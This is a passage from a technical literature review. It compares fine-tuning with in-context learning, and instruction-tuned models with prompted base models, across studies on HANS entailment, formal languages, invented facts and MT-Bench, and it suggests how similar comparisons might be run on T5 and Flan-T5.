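Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE comparison on Pythia, another family of decoder-only base models. At 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights, fine-tuning's lead on HANS was 2, 5, 0, 8 and 6 points with checkpoints chosen on RTE, and 5, 7, 8, 14 and 9 points with checkpoints chosen on HANS. The OPT result therefore probably doesn't depend on some oddity of OPT. But the largest Pythia has less than half as many weights as the OPT model at which the lead disappeared, so these results don't show whether the lead would also disappear in a Pythia model of that size.

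### Choosing a checkpoint

When the checkpoint for the 30-billion-parameter OPT was chosen by accuracy on the training dataset, fine-tuning trailed in-context learning by 2 points with RTE examples and tied with it with MNLI examples. When the checkpoint was chosen by accuracy on HANS instead, with the same model and training data, fine-tuning led by 6 points with RTE examples and 10 points with MNLI examples. Fine-tuning evidently produced checkpoints that generalised well, but accuracy on RTE or MNLI was not enough to identify them.

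In some runs, accuracy on HANS fluctuated heavily during training. Keeping the last checkpoint often worked on RTE but usually gave poor results on MNLI.

Selecting a fine-tuned model by its HANS score uses the test data, which favours fine-tuning in two ways. The highest of many fluctuating scores is partly luck, and the selection uses information about the unfamiliar data that the prompted model never receives. A researcher could give in-context learning a similar advantage by choosing among prompts. With the best of ten sets of demonstrations, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 65.4 percent on HANS using RTE examples and 72.3 percent using MNLI examples, 5 and 16 points above its averages. Choosing among ten sets requires ten times as many labelled examples, so this comparison isn't equal either, but it shows that prompts also vary in quality.

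Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a checkpoint with a large test set is unrealistic, and they checked how many examples are needed. In three runs of the 13-billion-parameter OPT, trained on 128 examples, accuracy on 50 random HANS items correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the whole set. Fifty labelled items would therefore be enough to find a good checkpoint. But that is about three times the 16 examples used in the main experiment, so a fair comparison would let the prompted model use them too.

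Fine-tuning can also use more data than fits in a prompt. The larger OPT models improved on HANS as the number of training examples rose to 128, while the smallest improved only on the training dataset. These results are relevant to anyone with more than a few dozen examples, but they do not compare the two methods on the same data.

### Three requirements and a test on artificial languages

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier comparisons conflict because they were not properly controlled. They set three requirements:

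1. The task must be precisely defined, with a clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data and no chance that the model has trained on it before.
2. Both methods must receive the same examples, and each must run at its best settings.
3. The score must mean the same thing for both methods.

To meet the first requirement, they used formal languages, which are sets of strings that a fixed grammar can produce. In one of their grammars, a symbol turns into "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and higher-level rules combine these pieces into long strings of digits. The model gets sample strings with no instruction, either as training data for up to 50 passes or in its prompt.

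The third requirement rules out comparing the raw probabilities that a model gives to new strings. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the text before the string, so either can shift all the probabilities at once. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested whether a model can tell valid strings from strings made invalid by a single edit. Their score, called AUC, is equivalent to

P(loss(s) < loss(s′)),

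the chance that a random valid string s has a lower loss, and so a higher probability, than a random invalid string s′. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open decoder-only models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia and OPT families. None of the models had been instruction-tuned, and the researchers leave instruction-tuned models to future work.

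After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. In-context learning scores varied much more, with family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral when the prompt contained up to 32 strings. Model size predicted these scores poorly, since a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was in the best group and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was in the worst. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning scored higher for most models, but in-context learning came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

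OPT and Pythia, the two model families that Mosbach and colleagues used, averaged only 0.64 and 0.61 with in-context learning. If these models also make poor use of entailment demonstrations, fine-tuning's leads on HANS may be larger than they would be for a Qwen or Mistral model of the same size.

To test the methods on unfamiliar data, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule. This tie could mean that the methods generalise equally well or that neither can handle larger changes. It is also unclear what a good learner should do here, because the first change replaces "1 2 3" with "1 3 2" and nothing in the training strings suggests that this is valid. On HANS, by contrast, the meaning of entailment stays the same and only the misleading word overlap is new. The tie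 is therefore weak evidence against the HANS results.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the same grammar with tokens that are rare in pretraining data, and performance dropped far more for in-context learning than for fine-tuning. In-context learning depends on what the model learned about those tokens in pretraining, because prompting doesn't update the weights as fine-tuning does.

The second requirement is hard to meet completely. Ghosh and colleagues took the best result from 50 training passes for fine-tuning, and the best from showing the examples 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times for in-context learning. Repeating the examples generally made the results worse, so fine-tuning had more useful settings to choose from. They also gave both methods the same data but not the same amount of computation, since fine-tuning needs more computation at the start and prompting needs more for every answer.

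### Does the criticism of the OPT experiment hold?

According to Ghosh and colleagues, the OPT experiment partly meets the first two requirements but fails the third because it uses a generative measure. "Generative" does not describe the measure well. Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right word, "Yes" or "No", was more probable than the wrong one, rather than comparing raw losses. Ghosh and colleagues used nearly the same rule in their own comparison on MNLI.

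The criticism is more convincing when limited to answer bias. A prompt can make "Yes" more probable for every item, regardless of content. If that bias is strong enough, the model always answers "Yes" and scores 50 percent on HANS, even if it gives "Yes" a somewhat higher probability when that answer is correct. AUC across items would reveal this difference, because shifting every item's score equally does not change the AUC. Mosbach and colleagues did not correct for such biases, so some of the chance-level scores for prompted OPT models may reflect a preferred answer rather than a failure to learn.

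The criticism that OPT had already seen the test data may be right, but it is unproven. MNLI dates from 2018, so any of these models could have seen it in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Qwen-2.5-7B did much better on MNLI than other models with both methods. That might be because Qwen had seen the data or because it is a better model, and neither explanation is evidence about OPT.

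Their MNLI comparison is consistent with the OPT experiment, since fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on both familiar and unfamiliar data. However, their unfamiliar data was sentence pairs from a different genre of text, which is a milder test than HANS, and the change of genre made little difference to the comparison.

### Learning new facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reached a different result with a different kind of task. Their models had to learn facts from text and draw conclusions from them, whereas an entailment example mainly shows a model which question to answer. They mostly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and either put the entire training set in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on it. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only one document in eight, because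 longer prompts interfered with the model's performance.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning differed most clearly on a set of 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the training text always gave the name before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she directed. The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the name from four options. The model was nearly always right with in-context learning, but after fine-tuning it scored near zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

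The score was that far below chance because the training text also included other celebrities, whose descriptions came before their names. Fine-tuning had trained the model to produce those names after a description, so it always favored them, regardless of what it had learned about the right person.

In-context learning was also ahead on the other tests, though by varying amounts:

- On 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to recognise the reversed statement. The advantage was noticeable but smaller.
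- On 69 syllogisms with nonsense words, fine-tuning did better than chance and in-context learning did much better still.
- On 2,200 documents about an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, the advantage was moderate. It nearly vanished for categories about which the documents gave only one fact.

Nonsense words make the tasks new to the model but also make prompts harder for it to use. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, in-context learning became much less accurate. The result also depended on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning fell behind fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

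Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data stated the conclusions explicitly. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training text, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat in-context learning. The weights can evidently store the conclusions, but ordinary fine-tuning on the original text does not produce them. Since a prompted model wrote the additions, in-context learning deserves part of the credit for the improved scores.

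One smaller experiment is closer to the usual few-shot setting. The model had to learn from worked examples how to apply an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning generally did better with few examples but changed little as more were added, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The model handled new combinations of familiar expressions about as well as combinations it had already seen, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder kinds of generalisation.

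These results are also hard to attribute because the prompted Gemini had been instruction-tuned, which may have given it practice in answering questions about documents in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues do not specify whether they fine-tuned the same version. They matched the information available to the two methods fairly closely, but the advantage of in-context learning could still come partly from earlier supervised training. Mosbach and colleagues left out Flan-T5 because of this possibility.

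### Why the studies disagree

| Comparison | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Task | Better on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | T0, instruction-tuned | GPT-3 and T5-LM, untuned | Classification and multiple choice | Not tested |
| Mosbach and colleagues | OPT and Pythia, untuned | The same | Entailment | Fine-tuning, or level |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 18 untuned models | The same | Formal languages | Level |
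| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini, version not specified | Gemini, instruction-tuned | Facts and inferences | In-context learning |

The most consistent pattern across these studies is that how well in-context learning works depends heavily on the model. OPT needed 30 billion weights to do much better than guessing on HANS, and Gemini's advantage partly reversed in a smaller version. Across the 18 models tested on formal languages, in-context learning ranged from poor to nearly as good as fine-tuning, while fine-tuning varied much less. A study that uses models with weak in-context learning will therefore tend to favour fine-tuning.

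*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to read some of fine-tuning's leads in this way. Let Γ_A be the improvement from learning in context and Γ_B the improvement from fine-tuning on the same examples. If all the examples fit in the prompt and the model keeps the information in them, then on average

Γ_B − Γ_A ≤ dec_A,

where dec_A is the loss caused by the model's imperfect use of the information in its context. A lead for fine-tuning then shows that the prompted model failed to use at least that much of what it had.

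The theorem measures information rather than accuracy, and it assumes that the test item comes from the same task as the examples, so it applies better to new RTE items than to HANS. On new RTE items, fine-tuning was 8 points ahead of in-context learning at 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, but only 0 to 1 point ahead from 6.7 billion upwards. Larger OPT models may waste less of the information in their prompts, which would explain the smaller gap, but differences in accuracy cannot confirm this.

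When the examples do not all fit in the prompt, fine-tuning can outperform even a model that uses its prompt perfectly, because fine-tuning can use more information. But if a fine-tuning method can store only a little information in the weights, less than the model gains from its prompt, more training data will not make it match in-context learning.

The type of task also matters. A pretrained model may already have learned much about entailment, so either method might need only 16 examples to bring out that knowledge. The facts about invented celebrities, however, appear only in the training text. A prompted model has the relevant sentence in its context when it processes the question, while a fine-tuned model must have stored the fact in a usable form before seeing the question. This difference probably explains why in-context learning did so well on reversals but had no comparable advantage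 on HANS.

### What carries over to encoder-decoder models

None of the matched comparisons included an encoder-decoder model. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) includes Flan-T5, but it measures how many labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to overtake a prompted one. On AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, a fine-tuned RoBERTa needed 300 examples to beat Flan-T5 with demonstrations, 100 to beat two decoder-only models with 7 billion weights, and 50 to beat the largest models.

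Flan-T5 with demonstrations also did better than the larger prompted models on SST-2, but worse on BoolQ. Both datasets belong to collections in Flan-T5's instruction-tuning data. These results help in choosing a model, but they do not show how much Flan-T5 learned from the demonstrations.

The finding most likely to hold for T5 is that fine-tuning works reliably across models, because T5 has always worked well with fine-tuning. The size of any lead over in-context learning is much harder to predict, because in-context learning performance varies greatly even between decoder-only models of similar size, and T5 has its own prompt format requirements.

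Applying the OPT procedure to T5 without changes would put in-context learning at a disadvantage. Since 32 RTE examples exceed 2,048 tokens, 16 would usually take about 1,000 tokens or more, roughly twice the length of T5's pretraining passages. Encoding each demonstration separately, as Lee and colleagues did, would avoid the long input. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how to choose the checkpoint, because for OPT that choice alone changed the result by up to 10 points.

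If the test task used a newly invented formal language, Flan-T5 would almost certainly have seen none of its strings during instruction tuning, so its scores could not benefit from earlier practice on the task. A researcher could compare fine-tuning and in-context learning on both T5-LM and Flan-T5 to see whether instruction tuning changes the gap between the two methods. Flan-T5's general practice with demonstrations would still be a confound.

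## Studies of whether tuned models and prompted base models behave alike

Instruction tuning may teach a model new abilities, or it may only let the model use abilities that its base model already shows when the prompt contains demonstrations. In the second case, much of the credit for Flan-T5's zero-shot answers belongs to pretraining. Comparing the accuracy of fine-tuning and in-context learning doesn't show which of these instruction tuning does.

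*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives an example of a base model inferring a rule from demonstrations. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 answers 12, adding one to the sum as in the demonstrations. On the access view, instruction tuning lets a model do the same thing when the prompt states the rule instead. On the rival view, supervised practice on many tasks also teaches skills that no demonstrations would have brought out.

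Several findings favour the access view. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not improve a model's knowledge or skills. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the models learned little more than how to begin a response and which style to use. The models that Hewitt and colleagues trained on responses without instructions also fit this view.

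In the four-score notation, a strong form of the access view predicts that s₁₀, the tuned model's score without demonstrations, roughly equals s₀₁, the untuned model's score with them. Lee and colleagues' results don't fit this prediction well, since T0 scored 7 points higher without demonstrations than T5-LM did with five. A weaker form holds only that some suitable prompt would bring out each ability in the base model. The weaker form is much harder to refute, because a low score for the base model may mean that the experimenters chose a poor prompt.

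Researchers have looked for correlated scores, similar internal states and equal performance, which are different kinds of similarity. Scores can be correlated even if one model is far better throughout, and two models with equal scores can fail on different questions. Two models can also have similar internal states just before giving an answer that they reached in different ways.

### Implicit in-context learning

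Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) present the best-known version of the access view in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They suggest that instruction-tuned models use an implicit form of in-context learning, which an instruction can trigger without demonstrations.

Lu and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Without demonstrations, the base models did little better than guessing on every task except Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of linguistic form. Instruction-tuned models could solve a range of tasks without demonstrations. Bonial and colleagues report that, across 1,000 experiments, these were largely the tasks that base models could solve with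 demonstrations. Lu and colleagues take this overlap as a sign of a common mechanism.

The study is more relevant to Flan-T5 than most because it includes T5, but both accounts pool results from the four model families. A pattern found mostly in decoder-only models may not hold for T5.

Instruction following in tuned models and in-context learning from demonstrations in base models can't rely on entirely the same mechanism. One well-supported account of in-context learning is pattern completion, in which a model that has processed A followed by B tends to produce B when A appears again. An instruction without demonstrations contains no such pair. The two could still share a later step, such as applying a skill once the model has identified the task, and "implicit" in-context learning may be nothing more than this shared step.

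Berti and colleagues question whether the findings apply to newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions. This is a good objection to any general claim that training after pretraining can't add reasoning ability, but it applies less to Flan-T5, because o3 also had extensive reinforcement learning.

Bonial and colleagues also cite a test in which models had to spot a faux pas in a short story, such as telling a host that one dislikes apple pie just before the host serves it. The two largest versions of Flan-T5 scored 0.4, the highest of the models tested, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. Bonial and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of relevant material in pretraining. Without a score for T5-LM with demonstrations, the result can't show whether Flan-T5 had reached the limit of its base model or gone beyond it.

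### Ninety instruction-tuned models

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, who had all worked on Lu and colleagues' study, tested the access view more directly in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and the 7 billion parameter version of Mistral, which are all decoder-only. The main training set contained 20,000 examples from 37 of the tasks used for FLAN in 2021.

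They compared five settings:

- the base model without demonstrations, as a control;
- the base model with real demonstrations from the test task's training data;
- a model tuned in the usual way, called FLAN, without demonstrations;
- a model called SampleGen, tuned to write two demonstrations of its own before answering;
- the base model with demonstrations written by SampleGen.

SampleGen is meant to separate identifying a task from solving it. If it can write useful demonstrations for an unfamiliar task, it must have identified something about the task from the prompt. Its own answer may not depend on the demonstrations it wrote, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to the base model.

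The table shows their average results for LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights on 14 of their 21 test sets, grouped by how closely the sets relate to the tuning data.

| Setting | Tasks in the tuning data | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.8 | 50.0 | 32.0 |
| Base model, no demonstrations | 37.5 | 50.6 | 25.9 |
| Base model, real demonstrations | 48.0 | 63.8 | 44.6 |
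| Base model, SampleGen's demonstrations | 45.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |
| FLAN, no demonstrations | 75.0 | 68.6 | 41.4 |
| SampleGen, answering directly | 78.5 | 67.2 | 40.5 |

FLAN leads the base model prompted with real demonstrations by 27 points on practised tasks and by about 5 on related ones, but trails it by 3 on unrelated tasks. This is the best evidence for the access view, because the advantage of tuning disappears where practice on similar tasks can't help. However, on three of the six unrelated tasks both models scored within about 4 points of guessing, so their similar scores there show only that neither could do those tasks.

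SampleGen's demonstrations raised the base model's average score on unrelated tasks by 12 points, but almost all of the gain came from two tasks. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the score rose from 0.7 to 52.0 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the base model had mostly failed to answer in the required form, which almost any demonstration might have corrected.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models can solve only tasks that base models can solve with demonstrations. Their results support this for the unrelated tasks but not in general. On QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question, the base model scored 51.3 percent with demonstrations, about what guessing would give. FLAN scored 61.7 percent, although QNLI was not in its tuning data.

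Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2 on various mixtures and tested it on QNLI and MNLI, which they group as inference tasks. This experiment is also relevant to the entailment comparison that Mosbach and colleagues wanted to make.

| LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | QNLI | MNLI, matched genres | MNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with real demonstrations | 51.5 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| Tuned on text-generation tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 | 37.1 |
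| Tuned on all groups except inference | 66.3 | 51.2 | 53.1 |
| The same, with MNLI added | 68.0 | 64.8 | 65.0 |

Tuning LLaMA-2 on language-understanding tasks other than natural language inference still helped with inference, and it helped more than demonstrations did. Either the tuning taught the model something that carries over to inference, or the demonstrations were a poor way to bring out what the base model could already do. The low scores with demonstrations make the second explanation plausible. In both cases, removing entailment datasets from Flan-T5's tuning data would probably not remove all the help that tuning gives on entailment.

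### What the correlation can show

Bigoulaeva and colleagues base their main conclusion on a significant correlation between the scores of tuned models and those of prompted base models. Calculated from their averages for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the rank correlation between FLAN and the base model with real demonstrations is 0.68 across all 21 test sets. Even the base model without demonstrations, which can't do most of the tasks, has a correlation of 0.46 with FLAN.

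As with Mueller and colleagues' correlation, differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this result without any common mechanism, and they could also explain the overlap that Lu and colleagues found. Let dⱼ be the difficulty of task j, Tⱼ the tuned model's score and Pⱼ the prompted base model's score:

Tⱼ = a − dⱼ + uⱼ

Pⱼ = b − dⱼ + vⱼ.

Here a and b are constants, and uⱼ and vⱼ are whatever is peculiar to each model. Even if u and v are completely unrelated, the scores still rise and fall together because both contain dⱼ. If u and v have the same variance and are also unrelated to difficulty, the correlation is

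Var(d) / [Var(d) + Var(u)].

This is about 0.68 when difficulty varies roughly twice as much as the peculiarities do. The constants a and b don't affect the correlation, so it also can't show which model is better.

If a tuned model inherits its strengths and weaknesses from its base model, its scores should match that model's better than another's. The published scores don't show this pattern. FLAN's scores have a correlation of 0.68 with those of its own base model, 0.73 with those of the prompted 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, and 0.65 with those of the prompted Mistral. With only 21 test sets, these differences are too small to matter.

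Part of the correlation comes from mixing different measures, since translation scores rarely come near the accuracies on yes-or-no questions. But on the 14 test sets scored by accuracy, after subtracting the score expected from guessing, FLAN's scores still have a correlation of 0.70 with those of its own base model and 0.78 with Mistral's. The agreement therefore seems to reflect which tasks are hard for language models of this kind. Similar pretraining text could be one reason, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue, but so could ambiguous questions, wrong labels or the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

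A better test is to change the prompt and see whether both models respond in the same way. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite the prompt for SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, in increasingly convoluted language. They reasoned that if the tuned model's score did not fall as the base model's did, the tuned model might work in a fundamentally different way. After the first rewriting, the score of the base model with demonstrations fell from 63.7 to 52.3 percent, while FLAN's barely changed, from 61.1 to 62.2. After six rewritings, the base model scored 48.0 percent and FLAN scored 52.8.

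Bigoulaeva and colleagues interpret these results as a continued correlation, but by their own criterion the result of the first rewriting counts against that interpretation. Exposure to varied wording during tuning may have made FLAN less sensitive to it. Translating the prompt into Scottish Gaelic reduced performance in every setting to about chance, so that test can't distinguish the two views.

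### Similar states inside the model

Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, compared hidden states in LLaMA-2 rather than scores. For the same film review, they recorded the hidden state of the last input token, the vector from which the model predicts its next word, in three conditions: the original model, the same model with a demonstration in its prompt, and a copy trained on that demonstration.

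Duan and colleagues call this training instruction tuning, but it used only one to ten examples, normally of the test task itself. That makes it the same kind of training as the fine-tuning in the earlier comparisons. The results are therefore weak evidence about a model tuned on 1,800 tasks, and are more relevant to whether fine-tuning and in-context learning resemble each other.

In the 7-billion-weight model, the two adapted states had a similarity of about 0.9, while each had a similarity of almost zero to the untouched model's state. Duan and colleagues don't name their formula. The values would fit cosine similarity, the usual choice, which for vectors h and h′ is

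(h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

They conclude that in-context learning is implicitly instruction tuning, which reverses the direction of Lu and colleagues' claim. Their other results make the similarity less impressive:

- With wrong labels on the demonstrations, the two adapted states were only slightly less alike, so the similarity does not depend on learning the right answers.
- With a translation as the demonstration for a film review, all three states were alike. Two methods can thus produce similar states because neither has changed much.
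- In the 13-billion-weight model, the untouched state was also close to both adapted ones, so their similarity there is weak evidence that demonstrations and training had the same effect.
- In the middle layers, the two adapted states were much less alike than in the last ones.

The difference between layers matters most. The model calculates next-word probabilities directly from the final state, so if a demonstration and a round of training both prepare it to write "Positive" or "Negative", the final states are likely to be similar even if the earlier computations differ. The lower similarity in the middle layers suggests that the two methods produce the same output through partly different computations.

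Duan and colleagues also measured how training on one example changed the model's predictions of that example's text. Predictions of the review and its label improved more than predictions of the instruction. The researchers suggest that an instruction later leads the model to recall such examples, which then serve as demonstrations. This would explain how in-context learning could be implicit, but the test used the same example the model had trained on. Predictions of the review may also have had more room to improve than predictions of a short, predictable instruction.

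### Equal scores from equal numbers of examples

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tests whether demonstrations in the prompt can replace instruction tuning for open-ended requests. It uses MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answer to a request and its answer to a follow-up, each from 1 to 10.

Researchers tested several base models with URIAL, a fixed prompt containing a set of rules and three polished question-answer pairs. They compared the prompted models with the official instruction-tuned versions.

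| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, base with URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Tuned models usually did better, especially on the second answer, but their developers had used far more than three examples and often trained them on human preferences. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues took examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 carefully made requests and responses, and used the same number for demonstrations as for tuning.

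On first answers, tuning and demonstrations performed almost identically for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, demonstrations did better with 3 to 30 examples. Adding demonstrations stopped helping much after 10 to 30 for both models, while tuning continued to improve with more examples. Llama needed 2,000 to 4,000 tuning examples to match its best score with demonstrations. A few good demonstrations can therefore improve a single answer as much as tuning on far more examples, which supports the access view for this kind of request.

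Prompting and tuning had different effects on the second answer in a conversation, which is evidence against treating the two methods as equivalent. All the examples contained a single request and response. Adding more of them to the prompt made second answers worse, eventually worse than those of the base model with no examples, while tuning on them made second answers better. Prompting with two-turn examples partly solved the problem, raising Llama's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Tuning had improved second answers with single-turn examples alone, so the two methods generalised differently from the same examples.

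The base models scored above 6 on first answers even without demonstrations, using settings that always pick the most probable word and discourage repetition. Zhao and colleagues then varied how the demonstrations paired questions with answers.

| Demonstrations | Mistral, 3 examples | Llama, 3 examples | Llama, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 6.98 |
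| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 | 2.13 |

With three examples, the answers alone gave most of the benefit, so the demonstrations may mainly have shown the models what a good response looks like. With six, the questions mattered more. Pairing questions with the wrong answers greatly reduced Llama's performance, and it would not have done so much harm if the model had only copied the style of the answers.

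### Where tuned and base models part ways

If tuning only made a base model's abilities easier to access, a tuned model should still be able to do what its base model can do with the same prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found an exception when they tested whether models would follow reversed labels in the demonstrations, such as positive film reviews marked as negative.

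Instruction tuning made PaLM worse at following reversed labels in demonstrations but better at learning which label went with which kind of input. The tuned model, Flan-PaLM, is a decoder-only relative of Flan-T5, and it did no better than guessing even when every label was reversed. Flan-T5 had similar trouble when Li and colleagues used an instruction to reverse its answer words. It may therefore have lost the same ability, but nobody seems to have compared it with T5-LM on reversed demonstrations.

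To find out whether tuning creates a new process or reuses an old one, researchers would have to trace how the model computes its answers. One method is to look for circuits, small groups of components that together carry out a function. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists one such study of LLaMA-7B and three models fine-tuned from it, including the chatbot Vicuna. The base model's circuit kept its function in the fine-tuned models. This favours the access view for that circuit, though tuning could still add other circuits.

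No comparable study of an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The methods would need adjusting, because the first word of Flan-T5's answer depends on the decoder's state at its starting position rather than on the state of the last input token. Researchers could compare that state in Flan-T5, given only an instruction, with the same state in T5-LM, given demonstrations. To show that the two models use the same process, they would also need to transfer intermediate states from one model to the other and check whether the answers change as expected.
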